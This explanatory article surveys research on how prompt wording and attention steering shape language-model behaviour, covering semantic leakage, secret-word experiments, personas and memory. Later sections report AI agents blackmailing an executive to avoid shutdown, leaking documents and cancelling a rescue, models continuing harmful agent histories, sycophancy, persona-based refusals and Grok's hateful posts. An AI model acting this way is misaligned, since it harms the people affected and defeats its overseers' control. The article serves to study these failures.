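$$\phi_{h,A} = \sum_{t \in A} \alpha_{h,t}\,(v_{h,t} \cdot u_h)$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $v_{h,t}$ is its value vector, and $u_h$ is the direction in the head's output that favours the predicted token. A token with a high attention weight contributes little if its value vector points elsewhere. The calculation needs only one reading of the prompt, whereas PASTA needs thousands of trial runs to choose its heads.

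The effect of steering depends on which heads are steered. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, steering the heads V-Steer selected raised obedience to the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Steering a random half of all heads raised it to 58.6%, and when only the unselected heads were steered, it was 5.4%. Steering all heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones, but replies broke down into repetition more often (0.29% of the time, compared with 0.02%).

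V-Steer also adds very little time. Current models get much of their speed from programs such as FlashAttention, which calculate a head's output without storing the full table of attention weights. PASTA has to edit that table, so the model must build it for every new token. V-Steer changes the stored values once, before the answer begins. On Llama-3.1-8B, each token took 10.3 milliseconds without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with attention steering.

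Not all attention steering causes this slowdown, although Zeng and colleagues attribute it to attention steering in general. Nagendra Prasad et al. (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, note that InstABoost works with the fast programs because it applies its constant before the softmax. Another method, SEKA, avoids the table by editing the keys. In tests by Li, Niu and colleagues, SEKA added about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

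The main results come from Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system and user messages make incompatible demands, such as answering in English and in French. This table shows how often, in percent, each model followed the system instruction in one setting of the benchmark:

| Model | No change | Stronger wording | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 10.8 | 85.6 |
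| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9 | 31.7 | 92.0 |

For the stronger wording, the researchers added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. Attention steering reached 58% to 79%, better than the added sentence but worse than V-Steer. On IHEval, a broader set of conflicts, V-Steer raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-32B from 42.8% to 63.8%, close to the 65.2% of a method that requires extra training. V-Steer did not help with instructions hidden in the output of tools.

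These results depend on knowing where the conflicting instructions are. In the main tests, the software found their exact words by matching them against known text, which is rarely possible in a real conversation. A simpler version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, and it usually worked nearly as well on Control Illusion. But the user message also contains the question, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the simpler version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.1% to 57.6%, so V-Steer can cause over-focus too. Suppressing the user message less strongly reduced the loss to 1.9 points, while obedience in a conflict still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%.

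V-Steer strengthens whatever text its user selects, whether or not that text deserves priority. Control Illusion also includes prompts in which a chief executive and an intern make conflicting demands. When Zeng and colleagues used V-Steer to favour the intern, Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1% without steering.

### What the edits show about ordinary prompts

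Increasing the attention weight on an instruction can cause a model to obey it. The steering experiments are stronger evidence for this than a visualization of attention weights would be, because they change the attention weights while keeping the prompt's wording the same. They also show that Llama-3.1-70B could follow the system instructions it had been ignoring.

These results don't show that most disobedience comes from too little attention, or that instructions generally need more of it. When the system and user instructions on IHEval agreed, V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 55.6% to 53.6%. The comparison with stronger wording also tested only one added sentence, and a better-written prompt might have done more. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that simply repeating the instructions helped a good deal. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by around 20% when the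 instructions appeared only at the start, but by only around 5% when the prompt repeated them at every turn.

Attention weights alone also do not measure a token's influence. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "Spill the ___", and told it not to use the obvious word. Where the model strongly favoured that word, it obeyed on about half the prompts. As it began its answer, the words "Do not" had an average attention weight of 0.006 whether it went on to obey or not. The forbidden word in the instruction had 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't.

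The two groups of prompts separated only in the last six of the 28 layers. When the model disobeyed, the feed-forward blocks in those layers pushed harder towards the forbidden word, and attention pushed against it less. The attention weights were nearly equal in both groups, so attention's weaker push probably came from the value vectors. But Rana averaged the weights over all heads, and a few important heads could have differed without changing the average much.

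Researchers had argued about what attention weights mean well before these methods existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights generally correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. They also found very different weights that gave almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the search for alternative weights separated them from the rest of the model, which had learned to produce and use its weights together. The alternative weights also performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022).

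Much of the original evidence came from recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and the correlation was stronger in models without recurrence. Steering does not settle the dispute, because changing attention weights can affect an answer even if the original weights are a poor guide to why the model gave its original answer.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can use them, but someone who uses a commercial model through an app or a programming interface can usually change only the text. Changing the text tends to move attention weights much less. In Qwen2.5-7B, the capitals that Dillitzer and colleagues tested added only about two percentage points of attention. For text that starts with a share of 0.10, steering would need a multiplier of only about 1.2 to produce the same increase.

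## How words in a prompt colour unrelated writing

Attention steering strengthens selected words, but the other words in a prompt also affect the answer, even if they have nothing to do with the request. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, introduced the term semantic leakage for cases where the output is more closely related to an irrelevant word in the prompt than one would expect in natural text.

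In other examples, a model told that a man liked koalas gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves, and a model asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan suggested blueberry pancakes. Even the literal sense of an idiom can leak into the output. In one story, a woman who got "cold feet" when it was her turn to speak stayed at home a day later with a hurt ankle.

### Measuring semantic leakage

Gonen and colleagues compared each test prompt, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", with a control prompt that left out the koalas. A separate program then calculated how close in meaning each answer was to the word "koalas". If the two similarities are $s_{\text{test}}$ and $s_{\text{control}}$, each pair of answers scores

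$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} < s_{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

The average over all pairs, as a percentage, is the Leak-Rate. A model that ignored the koalas would score about 50%.

The study used 109 test prompts on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Every model scored above 50% on all three similarity measures, with results between 61.2% and 85.5%. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also judged which answers were closer to the word. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures.

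If a share $q$ of the pairs always leak and the rest go either way by chance, the Leak-Rate is $q + (1-q)/2$. A Leak-Rate of 75% then means that half of the pairs always leak, not three-quarters. Gonen and colleagues also chose words with strong associations, so the words of an ordinary prompt probably leak less often.

### Whether the associations are mistakes

Some of these associations may be reasonable. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. On one measure, the Leak-Rate for the colour prompts rose from 60.7% for the smallest model to 77.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, then fell to 73.4% for the largest. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate was so high mostly because it often repeated the colour from the prompt.

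One of the new prompts gave the colour of a house and continued "She saw a". The smallest model wrote "tree in the yard" whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. The largest model wrote about a ghostly figure when the house was charcoal black and a squirrel when it was chestnut brown. Smilga argues that this kind of leakage makes text richer and more varied. If so, a low Leak-Rate may only show that a model makes little use of its context.

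Emotional tone can leak too. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence such as "I missed the morning bus again", followed by an unrelated sentence to complete. Negative sentences affected the tone of the completion more than positive ones did. Larger models in the same family leaked less tone, the opposite of Smilga's overall trend. Köprü and colleagues write in one place that prompting cannot prevent this leakage and in another that it can.

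A model that completes the sentence about yellow might be building a picture of one person, since someone who likes yellow could enjoy driving a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

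Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender stereotypes. In one prompt, someone walked past a cosmetics store, and the model had to give the person's likely gender. Passing mentions of things stereotyped as female raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the stereotypes, a passing mention had 73% of the effect of a sentence in which the person shopped at the store or took part in the activity.

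A model therefore doesn't need to connect the word with the person. However, adjacent sentences usually belong to the same text, and a writer who has just mentioned koalas may well stay with the theme. A stricter test would include an instruction to keep the theme out.

### A secret word and two stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word in the system prompt and told it not to mention the word or hint at it. The user message asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. The secret word never appeared in a story, but its theme often did. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

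Holtzman and West measured this with a two-choice test. A reader model, normally the same model that wrote the stories, received two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing scores 50%. Some readers tended to pick whichever story came first, so the test presented each pair in both orders. A reader that always picks the first story is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50%.

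The test used 15 words, including concrete objects, abstract concepts and neutral words such as "invoice". Each model completed 420 trials, covering all 105 pairs of words, with each word of a pair as the target and in both orders. A second run gave the writer a stronger instruction to actively avoid any theme, image or word choice associated with the secret. In a separate test of the stories written under the plain instruction, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the secret word.

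| Model | "Do not reveal" (% correct) | "Actively hide" (% correct) | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 of 30 |

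Smilga's objection is weak here because the models had explicit instructions not to hint at the word. A theme that helps the reader find the word violates those instructions, even if it suits the story well.

The scores are less precise than 420 trials would suggest, because they come from only 15 stories per model and instruction. Each story appears in 56 trials, so one story that happens to suit its word can raise the score noticeably. If the 15 stories were the only independent data, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because four models scored above 70% and the same four also scored above 50% with two other word lists. Those four scored lower, between 60.0% and 69.5%, with 15 common nouns picked at random.

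Holtzman and West also tried a system prompt that didn't tell the model to keep the word secret. Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 then scored between 97% and 100%. But the whole prompt was "Your word is" followed by the word, which a model could easily take as a request to write about it. Telling the model not to reveal the word lowered the scores of Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 points. It made no difference to Opus, which scored 78% either way.

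### Why avoidance can be detected

Told to actively hide the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man called Marcus who throws a plate at the kitchen wall, drives off with "the speedometer needle climbing past ninety" and beats a desk to pieces. A reader looking for the story about patience will wrongly pick the other one because the secret word influenced this story.

A score below 50% can therefore carry as much information as a score the same distance above it. If a reader is right in a share $a$ of the trials, someone who always takes the opposite answer will be right in a share $1-a$. Assuming that the reader errs equally often in both directions, each answer carries

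$$I(a) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about which story has the secret. This is 0 at 50%, and 0.19 at both 25% and 75%. Llama 4's score of 79.3% under the plain instruction gives 0.26 bits. GPT-5.4's score of 8.8% under the stronger instruction gives 0.57, so the order to avoid every trace of the word produced the clearest trace in the table.

To use this information, the reader has to know that the writer was avoiding the word. Holtzman and West told the reader models to look for conspicuous absences. This raised Opus's score from 25.0% to 59.5% and Grok 4's from 30.3% to 69.8%, but four other models stayed below 50%. Reversing the models' answers would have worked better for most of them.

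The stronger instruction did help against a reader that had to name the word without a list of candidates. Across all seven models, exact guesses fell from 45 in 210 attempts to 2.

A model's habits can also reveal a hidden word. When Sonnet had to hide a word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". It wrote about a hospital waiting room when the word was "lighthouse". Someone who had seen several of these stories could have picked out that one because it had no lighthouse.

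GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% under the plain instruction is more doubtful. Holtzman and West treat it as a reversed signal, like the ones from active hiding. But when Opus and DeepSeek read the same stories, they scored 43.3% and 50.0%. GPT-5.4's scores for individual words ranged from 0% for "bracket" and 4% for "copper" to 100% for "entropy", so a few stories that happened to suit another word could have pulled down the average. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with the two other word lists, so the effect may still be real.

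### Task, placement, model size and decoys

How much the secret showed depended heavily on what the model had to write. The table gives the percentage of correct choices under the plain instruction. The secret was in the system prompt for every column except the last.

| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes | Stories, secret in user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 88.6 |
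| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 55.5 |

Short jokes did not reveal the secret word because the models hardly varied them. Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Suppose a secret word triples the odds of a related subject. If a model is equally likely to set a story at sea or in an office, a word related to the sea raises the probability of the sea from 50% to 75%. But if the model would normally write a related joke only 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 3%, so it still writes its stock joke almost every time.

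The essays were nearly as long as the stories, so length alone does not explain the difference. The models had to argue for or against a statement in five paragraphs, which leaves less room for setting and imagery. Llama 4 was the exception because it leaked the secret through its choice of topic. When the secret was "violin", for example, it wrote about the power of live music.

Every model leaked more when the secret was in the user message than when it was in the system prompt. This is mildly reassuring about system prompts, although the difference for Opus was only 1.4 points.

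It is unclear how much model size affects leakage. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But if these models read their own stories, as in the main test, the small ones may have scored low because they were poor readers. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for DeepSeek itself, so a stronger reader can find more in the same text. Smilga used the same measure of similarity for every model and found some leakage even at 0.5 billion parameters.

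Holtzman and West also tried to redirect the leakage with a decoy, a second word that the prompt told the model to focus on instead. With Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, but the reader could identify the decoy 71% of the time. With DeepSeek and Opus, the score for the secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and with Sonnet the decoy did not displace the secret. A decoy may help protect a secret, but it doesn't help someone who wants writing free of unrelated themes, because it mostly replaces one theme with another.

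### Does a model have to attend to a word to avoid it?

Holtzman and West suggest that leakage happens because a model must attend to a word to avoid it, which gives the word a path into the text. If "attend" refers to attention weights, the model attends to every word in its input. It would then have attended to the secret when writing the short jokes too, and they did not leak it, so attention to the secret may be necessary for leakage but can't be enough to cause it.

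Their evidence is behavioural, as they did not measure attention weights or activations. In the decoy test, the reader tried to name the words. Out of 75 trials, it guessed the secret in 12 and the decoy in 9, and in no trial did it guess both. They take this as some evidence that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But if the two outcomes were unrelated, both would be expected in only about 1.4 trials (12 × 9 / 75), so finding none is weak evidence.

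Measurements have not shown that models generally pay more attention to forbidden words. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared a prompt that forbade a concept with one that forbade an unrelated concept, and found no statistically significant difference in the average attention weight on the first concept's tokens. A few attention heads did give the forbidden concept more weight, and these could still be responsible for the leakage.

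The evidence better supports a looser version of the explanation, in which the word's meaning stays available inside the model while it writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati could detect a forbidden concept in the activations even when the prompt described it without naming it. The leakage in the stories differs from the rebound that Mann and colleagues measured, because the word's associations appeared but the word itself did not.

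Researchers could test the attention explanation by blocking attention to the secret word after the model has read the prompt. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, made this kind of edit for another purpose. They looked for words in a problem that influenced the model's response even though the model judged them irrelevant to the problem. They then set the key and value vectors of the most influential of these words to zero, so that it contributed nothing more through attention, and had the model answer again. This raised accuracy on reasoning tests by up to 8.9 percentage points.

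If the same edit to a secret word removed its theme from the stories, that would support the attention explanation. But the theme might survive, because later tokens in the prompt can already carry the word's meaning before the edit takes place.

### Longer and more realistic prompts

The system prompt in the secret-word experiments was only a few sentences long, and the secret word was almost the only thing in it that could suggest a subject for a story. A company's system prompt is usually much longer and covers many subjects, which may hide the influence of any one word, as Holtzman and West point out. Most requests to a chatbot also give the model less freedom than "write a short story" does.

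The difference between tasks is the finding most likely to apply to real system prompts. A system prompt is more likely to colour a birthday poem than an answer about opening hours, because the model has more to choose when writing the poem. The scores will not apply, since real system prompts seldom consist of one vivid noun.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Many assistants store facts about a user, called memories, and add them to the system prompt of later conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a realistic system prompt containing between 4 and 16 memories, then asked questions to which some of the memories were irrelevant. The irrelevant memories inappropriately influenced the answers in a median of 53% of cases, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 reasoning model.

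These figures are too high to use as estimates of everyday failure rates, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases where models failed and counted a case as a failure if even one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, models that fail in as few as 22% of single replies could have a failure rate of 53%. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Memories evidently leak much more when they are thematically related to the question.

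Organizing the prompt better reduces leakage a little. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same test but grouped the memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule". The best version, which let a second model add headings where the standard ones did not fit, reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models and slightly improved their use of relevant memories. Removing memories that were not similar enough to the question lowered average leakage more, from 56.2% to 24.4%. But the models then failed to make full use of relevant memories in 71.3% of the cases that called for them, up from 23.3%.

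Some influence is too subtle to notice by reading the answer. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine tasks and varied which of one user's memories were in its input. A classifier trained on the model's output could tell, better than chance, whether a particular memory had been present. It was much more reliable than a judge that looked for explicit mentions, and it sometimes succeeded when the answer did not discuss the memory. The test covered only one user profile, so it shows that such traces exist but not how common they are.

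Fairoze and colleagues also told eight models to protect a number. When the input contained several numbers, a trained reader could recover only the protected one, because the models tended to avoid writing it. This is the same kind of signal as in the furious story about Marcus, but with longer and more cluttered prompts. With Opus, the reader did no better than chance when the request for secrecy was casual, and did best when the instruction was most emphatic. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, so its stories in the secret-word test may also contain traces that only a reader trained on its output could find.

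Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely whatever the wording, so softer instructions would not have helped with that model. The only certain way to prevent this kind of leakage is to leave the secret out of the prompt.

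## What a system prompt changes beyond what it asks for

A word in a prompt can give an unrelated story the wrong theme. An instruction can do more damage, because a model may follow it in situations its writer never considered.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a report from April 2026, tested small models as email agents in a fictional company. The agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Adding three lines to the system prompt stating that all strategies were acceptable raised Ministral 8B's blackmail rate from 18% to 68% and Gemma 3 12B's from 28% to 61%. Three other small models stayed at 0% or 1%.

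A follow-up in May covered 22 models from nine developers. It added one scenario in which the model could leak confidential documents and another in which it could cancel a rescue and let the executive die. The researchers compared up to five versions of the system prompt. One was the plain version, and the others told the model not to endanger human safety, that a compliance team would review its actions, that nobody would review them, or that all strategies were acceptable. They ran each combination 100 times, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had done the harmful thing. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail:

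| Model | Plain prompt | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 85 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between two versions of the prompt, at 94 percentage points. The effect also depended on the scenario. The safety instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's leaks from 54% to 12%, a much larger relative drop than for blackmail.

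A model that stops blackmailing people after an instruction to protect them is just obeying. The permissive prompt is closer to over-application, because it never asks for blackmail. But it isn't a clear example, because the follow-up's version also allowed the use of personal information about stakeholders, which comes close to suggesting blackmail. Coverage was also uneven, since about 7,000 responses, at 100 per combination, cover only around 70 of the 330 possible combinations of model, scenario and prompt.

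Five recent Claude and GPT models scored 0% or 1% in every test they took. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the scenario as a test, which may have contributed to its score. Another kind of instruction can greatly change how these models respond. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps, and offered them two safe and two harmful ways to continue. With a neutral system prompt, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful option. With one added sentence requiring consistency with the earlier steps, they chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

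The sentence had little effect when the earlier steps were safe, so the model was applying a reasonable-sounding rule to a history it should have abandoned. Rodríguez Salgado switched off built-in reasoning where he could, and the models might do better with it on. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in new simulated workplaces researchers still found agents that altered records or hid a code change.

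### Personas

Most system prompts give the model a role. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that Neumann and colleagues found role or identity instructions in more than 90% of 1,309 system prompts. A company that tells its chatbot to be a cheerful gardener wants to change the chatbot's manner, presumably without making it worse at arithmetic.

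Some roles made early chat models answer worse. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. But in the role of a physically disabled person, it scored on average 33% lower than in the role of an able-bodied person. In 58% of its errors in the disabled role, it declined to answer, often citing the disability.

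The prompts partly invited this, since one told the model to mirror "the knowledge and abilities of this persona". But the idea that a disabled person can't do mathematics came from the model. Telling it not to make stereotypical assumptions hardly helped.

Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as biased if accuracy fell significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. By this standard, 80% of personas were biased in ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. The standard is loose. If each dataset had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the datasets were independent, the share of personas that would qualify by luck is

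$$1 - 0.975^{24} \approx 0.46$$

The figure for GPT-4-Turbo could therefore be mostly noise, unless the significance test was stricter than this. Chance can't explain why the disabled persona in ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets.

Later tests used personas with no stereotype about ability attached. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, told nine open models things like "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green" before 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured robustness on a task $T$ as

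$$\mathrm{Rob}(T) = \min_{p \in I}\,\bigl[M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)\bigr]$$

where $M$ is accuracy, $\varnothing$ means no persona, and $I$ is a set of irrelevant personas, such as the 12 names. The value should be zero. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, it differed significantly from zero on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem. Even if the names only added random noise, the lowest of 12 independent results would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations below the true value. But a separate regression over all the personas found a significant average drop, so picking the worst name doesn't explain everything. On a few tasks, every irrelevant persona in a set did better than no persona, so part of the effect may come from having an extra sentence in the prompt, whatever it is about.

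Expert personas did less harm. Lines such as "You are an expert in biology" had a positive or non-significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks. Very narrow expertise sometimes lowered accuracy. When Gemma-2-27B was given a niche expert persona chosen to fit each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, its accuracy fell on 22% of tasks and rose on half as many.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drop in accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Persona length is the most likely reason these results differ from those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who described each expert in a single sentence, while Hu and colleagues had a model write fuller descriptions. The tests and models also differed.

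Longer personas also helped more when the role was relevant. A detailed "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of JailbreakBench attacks that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from a minimal version. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas strengthen what models learn in assistant training, such as style and refusals, and interfere with facts learned earlier. Their results on a set of open-ended questions only loosely support this conclusion. Scores out of ten rose by 0.40 for reasoning and fell by 0.10 for mathematics, but a difference that small on a handful of questions may mean nothing.

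However, almost any persona raised the reasoning, coding and science scores of two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A persona expert in the subject helped no more than a randomly chosen persona. Hu and colleagues think the extra text prompted longer reasoning, which would mean the role itself didn't contribute to the gain.

Earlier researchers had found that prompting a model to be agreeable and honest could reduce measured bias. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that personality prompts strongly changed how models described themselves and the tone of their writing. But bias in their answers to questions stayed the same or grew, and their word associations barely changed. A developer who judged fairness by tone could easily miss the remaining bias.

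A role may also affect a model's activations when the answer doesn't show it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gave two small models six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, and used the same questions for every role. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the role. The difference for a given role was similar on questions inside and outside its field, although answers outside the field rarely expressed the role fully.

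This does not show that roles persist where nobody wants them. The prompts described habits that should appear on both kinds of question, and the researchers discarded answers that a judging model rated as showing too little of the role. The role's effect on answers may also be small. When the researchers added the role's direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations instead of using a prompt, the share of answers fully in role rose by at most seven percentage points.

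### Emphatic rules and word limits

Prompt writers often respond to a missed instruction by making it more emphatic. Anthropic warns that "CRITICAL" and "MUST" can make some Claude models overuse tools. This is probably because wording written for a model that often overlooked a rule is too strong for one that rarely does. The warning is based on the developer's experience, not measurements. The sentence in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment also had "MUST" in capitals, but his main comparison was with no rule at all, so it can't show how much the emphasis mattered.

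The harm from a length rule is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its coding agent's system prompt on 16 April 2026, because the new Opus 4.7 wrote too much. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The company had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing.

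After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It attributes the problem to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't report the size of the test or how many others showed no drop, so the 3% is a rough figure.

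The rule was about style, yet it affected the quality of code, possibly because what an agent writes between tool calls becomes part of its input, like a chain of thought. With a limit of 25 words, the model may have left out reasoning it needed later. Only the limit on final responses had an exception for harder tasks.

The brevity rule doesn't account for all the complaints, which began in March. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. It had reversed both by 10 April, before the brevity rule went live.

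### Stored preferences

Models often treat a remembered fact about the user as if it were an instruction. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives one example in which an explanation of language models opens with the user's taste in food, and another in which the answer to a question about buying a car turns into a lecture about preparing for a presentation. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to, and a model that recalls the user's liking for music with a strong rhythm. That memory is related to the request but unsuitable for it.

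Pulipaka and colleagues recorded some ways that irrelevant memories intruded on answers in their deliberately difficult cases. In one, the model applied the user's traits to a different person in the question. In another, a phrase in the question happened to match a phrase in a memory. Memories about education intruded most on questions about health. Reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 failed less often than the ordinary one (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed more often (91% against 76%).

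Memories can also make a model agree with the user too readily (sycophancy). Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model memories of the user's beliefs, then asked it questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, but they searched for hard cases and scored strictly, which inflates this figure too.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) compares models with and without memory, which makes it more useful for judging what memory adds. Models failed its sycophancy test 19.3% of the time on average without memory, and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with various memory systems. Memories also changed the parameters that agents chose when they called tools, and a wrong parameter can be harder to notice than an odd remark about food.

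The software that selects the memories causes part of the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved many entries even when a question had nothing to do with earlier conversations. It also attributes the intrusions to models giving retrieved memories too much attention, but its only evidence for this is attention weights.

### The Grok incidents

Outsiders can't tell whether Grok over-applied an instruction or simply obeyed it in its replies about South Africa in May 2025, because they don't have the exact wording. More of the wording is public for a second incident, on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the instruction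 on the day of the posts.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed different instructions. It said an update had put outdated code back into use for 16 hours, and it had identified the lines responsible through experiments. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. Others were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, Grok then matched hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused to engage.

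None of these lines is an instruction to be antisemitic. If xAI's account is right, Grok clearly over-applied the rule about tone, because the rule had no exception for tones that shouldn't be copied. But xAI gave no figures from its experiments, and Willison could not find the line about offending people in the published prompts. The deleted line about politically incorrect claims may also have contributed. xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying model, but that can be true only of the update, because how far a model goes in matching someone's tone depends on its training.

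### Why a rule's limits are hard to learn

People usually write a rule with one case in mind and don't say how it applies to others. A garden centre might tell a model to add a pet-safety warning to every plant recommendation without saying whether the rule covers a plastic fern, or a customer who only asks what a fern is. A new employee would work this out from the rule's purpose, but a model has to infer it from the wording and from similar cases in its training.

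Testing tends to hide mistakes of this kind. Suppose the chatbot gets 1,000 questions, 50 of which call for the warning, and it gives the warning in all 50 cases and in 3% of the other 950. The chatbot would get a perfect score on a test made up of plant recommendations, but about 28 of its 78 warnings, more than a third, would be out of place.

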